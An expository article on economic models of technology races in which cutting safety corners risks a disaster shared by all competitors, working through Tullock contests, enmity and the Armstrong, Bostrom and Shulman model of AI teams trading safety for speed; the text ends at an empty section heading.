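# Technology races in which cutting corners risks a disaster for everyone

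## What a race with a shared disaster consists of

In some technology races, a competitor can gain time by taking less care, but this risks an accident that would hurt every competitor, including the winner. Suppose two firms are developing the same new product, and whichever releases it first will own the market. Each has a month of testing left. A firm that skips the month will probably release first, but its product may have a fault that testing would have caught. A bad enough fault would ruin both firms, because the government would ban the whole technology and customers would avoid anything resembling it. It would also hurt people who never bought the product.

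The two firms are the contestants and the market is the prize. Effort is whatever a contestant spends to get ahead and cannot get back, such as salaries, machines and legal fees. The safety level, s, is the chance that a contestant's project causes no disaster. If a full month of testing removes all danger and skipping it leaves a one in ten chance of disaster, then skipping it lowers s from 1 to 0.9 and raises the risk taken, r = 1 − s, from 0 to 0.1. The shared loss, D, is the harm each contestant suffers in a disaster, whoever caused it.

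Most formal work on such races concerns advanced artificial intelligence, but the same structure can arise with other technologies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) names autonomous weapons, the weaponization of space, and synthetic biology with pandemic potential as plausible cases.

### The contest underneath

Without the shared danger, these races are ordinary contests. *An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) defines a contest as a situation in which several agents compete for a prize by using up valuable resources. In the races covered here, only the winner gets the prize, and no one recovers the resources they used. Patent races, elections and lawsuits have the same structure. Beviá and Corchón note that Alexander Graham Bell faced 600 lawsuits in securing his telephone patent.

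Every contest needs a rule that turns the contestants' efforts into chances of winning, which economists call the contest success function. In *Success in contests*, Levine and Mattozzi give it the same role in contest theory that the production function has in the theory of the firm. Two versions of the rule are common.

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays their own bid. If two companies lobby for a licence worth 10, and one spends 6 and the other 5, the first gains 4 and the second loses 5.

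In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two political parties that buy advertising. A party that buys three quarters of the advertising has a three-quarters chance of winning office.

Tullock's general form connects the two rules. It raises each contestant's effort to some power, and each contestant's share of the total is its chance of winning. With efforts of 3 and 1, the contestant making the greater effort has a 75% chance if the power is one and a 90% chance if it is two. As the power grows without limit, that chance approaches certainty and the contest becomes an all-pay auction, as *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) sets out. The power therefore measures how decisive a small lead is. In a race, a firm gains more from skipping a month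 of testing when a small lead settles the outcome. In a companion chapter on contest success functions, Beviá and Corchón put racing at the decisive end, where a little extra effort wins outright.

A contestant's payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus what it spent. Each contestant's best effort therefore depends on what the others do. The point where their choices settle is usually taken to be a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each contestant, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one.

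An equilibrium can also be a poor result for everyone in it. In a Tullock contest between two identical contestants for a prize worth 10, each spends 2.5 in equilibrium, by Corchón's formula. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Neither has a reason to change its spending alone, since moving to 3 or to 2 would slightly lower its expected payoff. If both spent only 1, each would still win half the time and would expect 4. But contestants acting separately would not keep to this, because one whose rival spends 1 does better by spending more.

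### What the shared disaster adds

In an ordinary contest, a sensible contestant never spends more than the prize is worth, so it can never lose more than that. Tan finds that losses are also limited in the standard models of when to make a risky investment, where the worst outcome for a firm is losing the money it put in. A contestant who stays out of the contest loses nothing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a research race (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), the research can cause a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both firms. They single out this shared risk as what separates their model from four decades of economic work on research races, in which firms pre-empt, overtake and discourage one another but the research itself endangers nobody.

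When a disaster would be shared, a firm that cuts corners also endangers its rival, which had no say in the decision. If a disaster would cost each of two firms 10, it would cost them 20 in total, but a firm deciding whether to skip testing counts only its own 10. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model of competing AI laboratories around this externality, with each laboratory bearing only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

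The disaster also harms the firm that cut corners, which is less usual. A factory that dumps waste into a river, by contrast, can sit upstream of the damage. In this sort of race, whatever ruins the market ruins it for the winner too, so a self-interested firm has some reason to be careful even if it cares nothing for its rival.

A firm that drops out of the race gives up its chance at the prize but is still harmed if its rival's product fails. In most risky businesses, by contrast, a cautious firm can let a bolder one go first and learn from its failure. Tan puts great weight on this difference, arguing that waiting does not protect a firm that expects to come second from the leader's mistakes. That is right if the rival's behaviour is fixed, and Tan does treat the rival's acceleration as the default. But a firm that no longer has anyone chasing it might well restore the month of testing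 it had cut. Models differ on whether restraint by one side makes the other more cautious.

### The payoffs, and enmity

A race of this kind can end in three ways for a contestant. It can win without a disaster, which is worth W. A rival can win without a disaster, which is worth L. Or a disaster can occur, which is worth −D no matter who caused it. L can be positive, because the loser may benefit from a rival's technology, or negative, because a hostile winner may dominate the loser.

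If only the winning project can cause the disaster, a contestant's expected payoff is

(chance that it wins) × (sW − rD) + (chance that the rival wins) × (s′L − r′D),

where s′ and r′ are the rival's safety level and risk taken. Spending on ordinary effort would come off this total. Put in W = 10, L = 0 and D = 10 for the two firms, with an even chance of winning whenever they behave alike. If both do their testing, each expects 5. If both skip it, with one chance in ten of a disaster, each expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5. And a firm that drops out while its rival skips the test expects −1, where leaving an ordinary contest would have brought it exactly 0.

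The models need only one number to describe the three payoffs. When a contestant compares gambles by their expected payoff, adding the same amount to every payoff, or dividing every payoff by the same positive amount, doesn't change its preferences. Adding D to all three payoffs gives W + D, L + D and 0. Dividing these by W + D makes a safe win worth 1, a rival's safe win worth (L + D)/(W + D), and a disaster worth 0.

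Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of AI teams that trade safety for speed, start from this 0-to-1 scale and write the value of a rival's safe win as 1 − e. They call e the enmity between the teams. Setting 1 − e equal to (L + D)/(W + D) and rearranging gives

e = (W − L)/(W + D).

If W = 10, L = 0 and D = 10, the payoffs are 10, 0 and −10. Adding 10 to each gives 20, 10 and 0, and dividing by 20 gives 1, 0.5 and 0. Enmity is 0.5, which means a firm values a rival's safe win halfway between its own safe win and a disaster.

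The number e is the highest risk of disaster the firm would accept to be certain of winning, if the alternative were a safe win by its rival. At e = 0.5, it would accept a risk of up to 50%. This matches the original payoffs, since equal chances of 10 and -10 average 0, which is what the firm gets from a rival's safe win. At e = 0, the firm does not care who wins and would accept no risk. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as the disaster. Values above 1 would describe firms that prefer the disaster to defeat, and Armstrong and colleagues leave those aside.

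The word "enmity" is a little misleading, because the formula doesn't include how competitors feel about each other. Two firms on friendly terms have an enmity of 0.5 in the example because the firm that loses the market gets nothing. If the loser instead got a consolation worth 6, enmity would fall to 0.2. If the loser still got nothing but the shared loss rose from 10 to 90, enmity would fall to 0.1.

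This also shows that the two models allow more similar preferences than Roussel and colleagues suggest. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and let the harm from a catastrophe exceed 1, which they present as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. But the older 0-to-1 scale can already represent such a catastrophe, as low enmity. If the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, then W = 1, L = 0 and D = 5, and enmity is one sixth. The models do differ in other respects. For example, Roussel and colleagues let each state only race or pause, while teams in the earlier model could choose any safety level.

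### How likely, how severe, and for whom

People often confuse how likely the disaster is in these races with how severe it would be and who would suffer it. "The risk is enormous" can mean that the disaster is likely, that it would be severe or that it would affect many people.

The contestants' actions affect the likelihood of a disaster, r, but in most of the models they cannot change its severity, D. Roussel and colleagues separate the two by fixing the chance of catastrophe at 15% when the winner has raced, then examining how the states' choices change as severity increases. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers about AI in general rather than a race between two states, so the figure is best treated as a placeholder.

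The product of a disaster's likelihood and severity doesn't fully measure its harm to the winner, because a disaster also destroys the prize. A 10% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 both give an expected loss of 10. But for a winner with a prize of W = 10, the 10% gamble is worth 9 − 10 = −1, while the 1% gamble is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1.

Some models use a single probability of disaster for the whole race. Others use a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Even a small hazard rate adds up. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1% a month makes a catastrophe about 11% likely over a year.

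A setback that only the winner can suffer is not a shared disaster, however severe it is. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how people and language models play a simplified AI race, includes a version of the game with this kind of private risk. Two companies choose a safe or an unsafe action in every round, and the one with more progress at the end wins a prize of 100. The winner then faces a possible setback, which depends on how often it chose the unsafe action. The loser faces no danger from its rival's unsafe actions, so a company can protect itself by staying behind.

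People outside the race are at the other extreme. In most of these models, "shared" means shared among the contestants. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about wider social losses. Gan likewise leaves out losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. If a disaster would mean a loss of 10 for each firm and 1,000 for the public, a self-interested firm still decides with D = 10, and its enmity is still 0.5.

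Given these parts, we can ask how much precaution self-interested contestants will take, and how that depends on the prize, the number of rivals and the size of the shared loss. We can also ask how far their precaution falls short of what would be best for all of them, or for everybody else. The remaining questions are whether a contestant can win by accepting more danger than its rivals will, and whether it would do better to disable a rival's project or to help make it safe.

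## How the chance of disaster lowers the value of winning

The example below illustrates how much precaution self-interested contestants would take when each side chooses both how much to spend and how many corners to cut. It adds a choice of risk to the standard Tullock contest. It is not a published result, and it uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

### A contest in effort and risk

Each contestant chooses an effort x and a risk r. Its speed is x·exp(kr), where k measures how much a given risk increases speed. With k = 6, a contestant can double its speed either by doubling its effort or by accepting about 12 more percentage points of risk. This is a large gain in speed for the added risk, and a smaller k would lead to less corner-cutting.

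A contestant's chance of winning, p, is its share of everyone's speed. W and D are as before, L = 0, and only the winner's risk counts. If all of a contestant's rivals take the risk r′, its expected payoff is

p(1 − r)W − (pr + (1 − p)r′)D − x.

Collecting the terms that contain p turns this into

pV − r′D − x, where V = (1 − r)W + (r′ − r)D.

V is what the contestant gains by winning instead of losing. It equals the prize multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, plus any reduction in danger from having this contestant win rather than a rival.

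At the best level of effort, the last unit spent brings in exactly one unit. Extra effort raises the chance of winning at the rate p(1 − p)/x, and winning is worth V, so

p(1 − p)V/x = 1, or x = p(1 − p)V.

Extra risk raises the chance of winning at the rate kp(1 − p). But it also makes a disaster likelier if the contestant does win, and a winner who suffers a disaster loses the prize and bears the shared loss as well. The best risk balances the two:

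kp(1 − p)V = p(W + D), or k(1 − p)V = W + D.

When n identical contestants all choose alike, each wins with chance 1/n and r′ equals r. V shrinks to (1 − r)W, and the two conditions become

1 − r = n(W + D)/((n − 1)kW)

x = ((n − 1)/n²)(1 − r)W.

For two contestants with W = 10, D = 5 and k = 6, 1 − r = 30/60, so each takes a risk of 0.5. Each spends a quarter of 0.5 × 10, which is 1.25. Against a rival who makes these choices, no other combination of effort and risk does better. If no disaster were possible, each would spend 2.5, as in the ordinary contest. (More rivals would push r up, through the fraction n/(n − 1).)

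### Self-deterrence

If a disaster has a 0.5 chance of destroying a prize worth 10, contestants put in the same effort as they would for a certain prize of 5, which is half what they would put in if the contest were safe. This restraint is called self-deterrence, and it arises because a prize is worth less when the winner is more likely to be destroyed with it.

The prospect of losing the prize also limits the risk each contestant takes. Suppose that a disaster destroyed the winner's prize but did no other harm, so that D = 0. Each contestant would still stop at a risk of two thirds, because further corner-cutting would endanger a prize it hoped to collect. A bigger prize wouldn't change this figure, because doubling W doubles both the reward for speed and what a winner stands to lose. Once D is above zero, the risk depends only on the shared loss relative to the prize.

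| Two contestants, W = 10, k = 6 | Risk taken | Effort | Expected payoff from racing | Expected payoff from quitting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster possible | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Disaster destroys only the prize (D = 0) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| D = 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −2.5 |
| D = 10 | 0.33 | 1.67 | −1.67 | −3.33 |

The shared loss, D, drops out of the effort condition but stays in the risk condition. A disaster hurts winner and loser alike, so a firm that wins by spending more only replaces its rival's 50% chance of disaster with an equal chance of its own. A firm that cuts another corner, however, raises the chance of disaster if it wins.

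Raising D from 5 to 10 therefore lowers the risk of disaster from a half to a third. Effort then rises from 1.25 to 1.67 because the prize is more likely to survive, so the contestants compete less by cutting corners and more by spending. They are still worse off. Each expects to lose 3.33 from a disaster instead of 2.5, because the loss has doubled while its likelihood has fallen by only a third. Bystanders whose losses hadn't changed would be better off. A large enough D would end the corner-cutting altogether.

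The risk of harming oneself may have limited the use of biological weapons. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a paper on how competitors divide resources between performance and safety, cites the argument that these weapons have seen little use, even though the treaty against them is weak, partly because they are so likely to infect the user. It is hard to tell from the history how much this risk mattered, because biological weapons also have limited military value, which would discourage their use even if the user were immune.

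### Why contestants stay in a race they would rather nobody ran

With D = 5, each contestant expects 2.5 from its half chance at a prize that survives half the time. It also expects to lose 2.5 from a disaster, and it spends 1.25. Racing is therefore worth −1.25 to each of them. If nobody raced, each would get 0. (The usual Tullock rule splits the prize evenly when nobody makes any effort, but in a technology race there would then be no product to own.)

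Both contestants would like to call the race off, but neither gains by quitting alone. A contestant that quits saves its 1.25 but gives up its chance at the prize. Its rival then wins for certain and, if it keeps its risk at 0.5, still causes a disaster half the time, so the quitter expects a payoff of −2.5. The outcome in which nobody races is also unstable, because either contestant could then win the whole prize with almost no effort and no risk.

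*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. In a large enough market, the firms race even though achieving the technology has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

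In the illustration, with D = 5 and k = 6, a contestant that knew it would win could expect 5 from the prize and a loss of 2.5 from a disaster, so winning would still be worth 2.5. But if taking risks added more speed, with k = 10, each contestant would take a risk of 0.7, and winning would be worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. Each would still race, because losing would be worth −3.5.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts a January 2026 interview with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The interviewer asked Hassabis if he would support a pause, provided all his rivals were certain to join it. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. An executive gives up nothing by saying he would stop if everyone else did,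 and a firm could want a joint pause while still expecting to profit from the race.

### Contests and auctions with externalities

Economists studied competitors who harm one another long before they modelled AI races. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) considers a seller with one object and several buyers, each of whom suffers if someone else gets it. The harm can depend on both who gets the object and who suffers. A buyer who refuses to take part can still be harmed because buyers cannot, in the paper's words, "escape to the moon".

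Suppose two buyers each value the object at 10 and would each lose 15 if the other had it. Each would pay up to 25 for it, the value of the object plus the feared harm. But the seller can collect nearly 30 by keeping it. The seller asks each buyer for slightly less than 15 and threatens to give the object to the other if that buyer refuses, so both pay.

The buyers would be better off if both refused to take part, since each would then get 0 instead of losing almost 15. But if one stays away, the seller lets the other have the object for slightly less than 10, so taking part alone is profitable. The same trap keeps contestants in the race, except that here the seller sets it on purpose. The scheme works only if the seller can commit to its threats, which Jehiel and colleagues assume.

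The article compares the result with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union and agreed to give them up. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. Ukraine was paid not to sell, as the model predicts. But the article also quotes an estimate that a working arsenal would have cost more than $5 billion a year to maintain. Ukraine therefore had a good reason to disarm even without the payments, and we can't tell from this case how much the fear of a sale contributed.

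The winner of this auction escapes the harm, so buyers pay extra to win. In a race between equally careless contestants, winning doesn't reduce the danger, so the shared loss adds nothing to what they spend. But if one contestant is more careful than the other, it has an extra reason to win, because its victory lowers the chance of disaster. Suppose it takes a risk of 0.3, its rival takes 0.5, and D = 5. Winning is then worth 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 8 to the more careful contestant, and 1 of that 8 comes from keeping the more dangerous project from winning. A contestant that believes it is the safest therefore has an extra reason to race, even if it is wrong.

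Staying out can still be the better choice. In *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996), some buyers do best by not taking part, although they still suffer the harm. Quitting the race could also be better if it made the remaining contestant more careful. In the illustration with D = 5, quitting would be better if the rival then cut its risk below 0.25.

In other contests, effort itself causes the harm, without any accident. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (2012), in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, solve a large family of two-player contests in which one side's effort can help or hurt the other, by an amount that may depend on who wins. In their slides on the same work, two firms compete in an all-pay auction and each firm's research spills over to its rival. If the spillover is the same for the winner and the loser, both firms bid as they would without it.

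Their formulas also cover harmful spillovers. Suppose the prize is 10 and each unit of effort lowers the rival's payoff by 0.5, whoever wins. Each side still bids anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal likelihood, but now expects −2.5, compared with 0 in an ordinary all-pay auction. Harm that falls equally on winner and loser thus lowers what contestants get without changing how hard they compete, so the absence of D from the effort condition is not peculiar to the illustration. If effort hurts a losing rival more than a winning one, both sides bid more, because winning reduces the harm they suffer.

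*A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) finds that, under the Tullock rule, each contestant's effort stays at a quarter of the prize, W/4, when a rival's effort affects the winner and loser equally, but changes when it affects only one of them. If each unit the loser spends takes a unit off the winner's reward, effort falls to W/5, or from 2.5 to 2 for a prize of 10. As in self-deterrence, contestants hold back because competing damages the prize.

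Another of their cases shows that a damaged prize doesn't always have this effect. Two sides fight a war, and the winner takes all the resources that neither side has spent on fighting, minus a fixed fraction that the war destroys. The size of that fraction doesn't change how much effort each side puts into fighting, because any resources a side holds back become part of the prize and are reduced by the same fraction.

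The illustration assumes, by contrast, that a firm still bears the cost of its effort after a disaster. That is reasonable if the disaster is a ban on the product, since the firm would still have any money it had not spent on the race. It is much less reasonable if the disaster kills everyone, because savings would then be worthless. If the firms counted the cost of effort only when no disaster occurred, and still took a risk of 0.5, each would spend 2.5 instead of 1.25, so the risk would no longer restrain their effort. For the worst disasters, self-deterrence may therefore do little to limit spending, though contestants would still have a reason to limit risk.

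All these examples treat the competitors as equals. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2023) study unequal competitors in contests where effort changes the value of the winner's prize. They find that a player who has higher costs and values the prize less can end up with the larger payoff, and that some players would gain by committing to a handicap. Their contests contain no disaster, but the result suggests that the stronger contestant in a race may not gain the most from it.

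### Where the illustration breaks

The contestants in the illustration are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected payoffs. Most people would refuse an even chance of winning 10 or losing 10, and a company that a large loss would bankrupt may be more cautious still. Such contestants would give the shared loss more weight relative to the prize, so they would take less risk than the formula implies. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, also find that under more general preferences, contestants spend a lot relative to small prizes and little relative to large ones. The formula for x, which makes effort proportional to the prize, would then overstate spending on the largest prizes.

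Hirshleifer, an economist who studied conflict, pointed out that Tullock's rule belongs to one of two standard families of contest rules. In Tullock's family, the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the competitors' efforts, and in the other it depends on the difference. The illustration combines the two, using the ratio for spending and the difference for risk. A different combination would change every number in the table, but the logic of self-deterrence would still hold.

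The contestants also choose only once, without seeing each other's choice, and the trap depends most on this assumption. Quitting brings −2.5 only because the rival carries on at the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology over time, and either can stop for good and keep the profits from what it has already built. A firm gains by continuing as long as its future profits grow faster than the hazard rate. If another month of development would raise profits by 3%, a firm continues when that month carries a 1% chance of disaster, but at 5% it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

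The race ends if each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped. Past a certain level of technology, a firm left on its own would stop at once, so either firm can stop first and know that the other will follow. But if news of a stop takes long enough to arrive, racing forever can become an equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. Even when news arrives sooner, each firm would prefer to stop second. The trap in the illustration therefore best describes rivals who can't see each other's decisions or can't respond to them in time.

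Finally, the model assumes that the contestants know exactly how much danger each cut corner adds. If both instead believe that every shortcut is a fifth less dangerous than it is, they cut more corners. With D = 5 and k = 6, they accept what they think is a risk of 0.6, but the true risk is 0.75. This is half again as high as the 0.5 they would have accepted had they known the real danger.

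## How competitors trade safety for speed

Real competitors differ in talent and money and often can't tell who is ahead, unlike the two contestants in the illustration, who know they are equally able. Armstrong and colleagues built their model around these differences. They published it as a technical report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. Roussel and colleagues credit it as the first formal account of how an AI race leads competitors to take fewer precautions.

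### The set-up

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's project can cause a disaster, which it does with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, and 0 if there is a disaster.

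Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the stronger one chooses a safety level of s = 0.6, for a score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The weaker team can win by choosing any safety level below 0.3. It would then build the technology first, with a chance of disaster above 70%.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ = 1, that is just enough for the least capable team possible to tie with the most capable one, if the more capable team takes every precaution. If μ = 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap between them. When μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

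### When nobody knows who is ahead

In one scenario, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

Since the teams are all in the same position, they choose the same s, and each wins with chance 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, the winner changes only if that team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. The chance that the team's capability is below the rival's by less than ε is ε/μ, wherever the rival's capability lies. Overtaking the rival raises the team's payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se, so the cut is worth (ε/μ) × se.

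The cut also makes a disaster likelier by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach such a point gradually, with each cutting its precautions a little further in response to the others' last cut.

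### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', more capable teams choose more safety. They don't add enough to lose their lead, so the most capable team still wins.

With two teams, a team of capability x wins with chance x/μ, so a cut of ε costs it ε × x/μ. To find the gain, let s′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. A rival's score then rises by only 1 − s′ for each unit of capability, and a cut of ε overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. The gain is therefore se × ε/((1 − s′)μ). Setting it equal to the cost gives se/(1 − s′) = x, and the solution is s(x) = x/(1 + e). The same steps with n teams give

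s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

The chance of disaster depends on the winner's safety level, and the winner is the most capable of n teams. Its capability has the density nxⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ. Integrating 1 − s(x) over that density gives a disaster risk of

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)),

provided μ is small enough that no team reaches full safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, this is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

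If all capabilities are public, each team can see exactly what it would take to win. Let Δ be the top team's lead in capability over the second team. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below the top team's minus Δ. Winning in this way would be worth s − Δ, where s is the top team's safety level, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which means as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The top team picks the highest safety level that keeps it in front:

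s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is at least e.

A team with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 would take a 50% risk of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.1 would take a 90% risk. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) as long as μ is no greater than e. At μ = e = 1, this is again 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A team that knows it is weak will probably lose. Cutting corners adds danger only if the team wins, so it has little reason not to cut them. Doing so brings it closer to stronger teams, which then have to respond. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, so its score is also half its capability. The scores therefore span half the range they would if every team had chosen the same safety level, and a small cut in safety is twice as likely to move a team ahead of its rival.

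When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close races. Two teams that can see they are nearly level both drop almost all their precautions. A wide enough lead makes a race safe, but widening it further adds no safety to offset the danger of close races.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
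|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The gap between the last two columns at μ = 3 comes from how often each kind of danger arises. If teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. If everyone knows everything, it takes only two leading teams that happen to be close, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ. (For the same reason, extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is large.)

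Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result when they claim in their abstract that danger grows the more teams know about their own capabilities and each other's. In their model, total ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge, but when e = 0.5 and μ = 1, letting teams that know their own capabilities also see each other's lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the report, and they recommend sharing information when enmity and μ are low and keeping it private when either is high. They also concede that secrecy can damage the trust that any agreement would depend on.

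Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the model to study one way to lower enmity, in which every firm promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives half its prize to causes that all the firms value as highly as their own victory, enmity halves. For two teams with public capabilities and μ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 67% to 42%. The promise lowers enmity less if the firms care little about the causes.

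### How much a small lead is worth

In this model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. Its two states still have random capabilities and choose safety levels, but the contest success function now makes the outcome depend partly on luck. The chance of winning depends on the difference in scores multiplied by a number m, called decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. At m = 1, a state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time, and at m = 6 it wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

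More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness (m) when states know no one's capabilities or only their own, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher in the most decisive races than in the least decisive ones. In their simulations of this case, risk climbs steeply as m increases, then declines slightly once m passes about 20.

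Luck also affects whether the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. If they discover a wide gap, the laggard has little reason to gamble and the leader can take precautions with little risk of losing. If they discover a narrow gap, both cut corners. In a decisive race, the added danger from narrow gaps outweighs the safety gained from wide ones. As luck comes to matter more, states that know they are evenly matched quickly restore their precautions, because a small cut no longer decides the race. States that know only that they are weak restore them more slowly. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, making capabilities public increases the danger when m is above 6 and reduces it when m is below 6.

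Even above 6, openness may add little risk. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues describe the extreme where any lead wins. At these values of μ and e, they give a risk of about 49% whether states know everyone's capabilities or only their own, and 20% if they know neither. Most of the added risk in this example therefore comes from states learning their own capabilities, which seems hard to prevent.

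Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should disclose their capabilities early, while progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the finish. But nobody can measure how uncertain progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident scientists and officials sounded at the time, for example in the Manhattan Project, and that confidence may have been misplaced. They also warn that unfounded excitement about rapid progress could make a race more dangerous, since states would cut corners for a lead worth less than they thought. Roussel and colleagues reach a compatible result. In their model, states that are certain the technology can be built are more inclined to race, and moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational.

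The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are less convincing than their mathematics. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as an example of a weak-looking state taking risks under secrecy, and suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But by their own account, the United States kept building after it learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965. The case also concerns how many missiles each side built rather than how carefully it built them.

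In both of these models, the competitors choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy causes a different problem when firms can react to each other. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Their model seems a better guide than the single-choice models for competitors trying to hold each other to a slower pace.

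### What safety costs

In the score c − s, each unit of safety takes away one unit of speed. This rate is only a choice of units. If full safety slowed a team half as much, the race would behave as if μ were twice as large. For two teams with e = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 50% to zero when neither team knows either capability, and from 67% to 42% when both teams know both. Precautions that slowed teams less would therefore help a great deal. The assumption that precautions reduce speed at all still needs defending.

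AI researchers also study the ability a model loses when its developers train it to behave safely, which they call the "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several studies that found such a loss, including one in which safety training disrupted a model's reasoning. But the loss can be small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data and has only a marginal effect on its general abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. Some safety properties even improve as models become more capable, as *Safetywashing* (2024) points out, so going faster can also make models safer in some ways.

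The reply is that competitors will take any precaution that doesn't put them at a disadvantage, whether or not they are racing, so the model covers only the precautions that do. These studies also measure how well a finished system performs, but a race depends on how soon it is finished. Testing can take a month even if it doesn't change the system's abilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from the division of scarce resources, without any subtraction.

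The assumption that each added precaution slows a team by the same amount is harder to defend. The first precautions probably slow a team only a little, and the last ones much more. If the first few barely slowed a team, no team would ever drop them, and the model's bleakest result, in which teams take no precautions, would disappear.

### Whether a careless project can win

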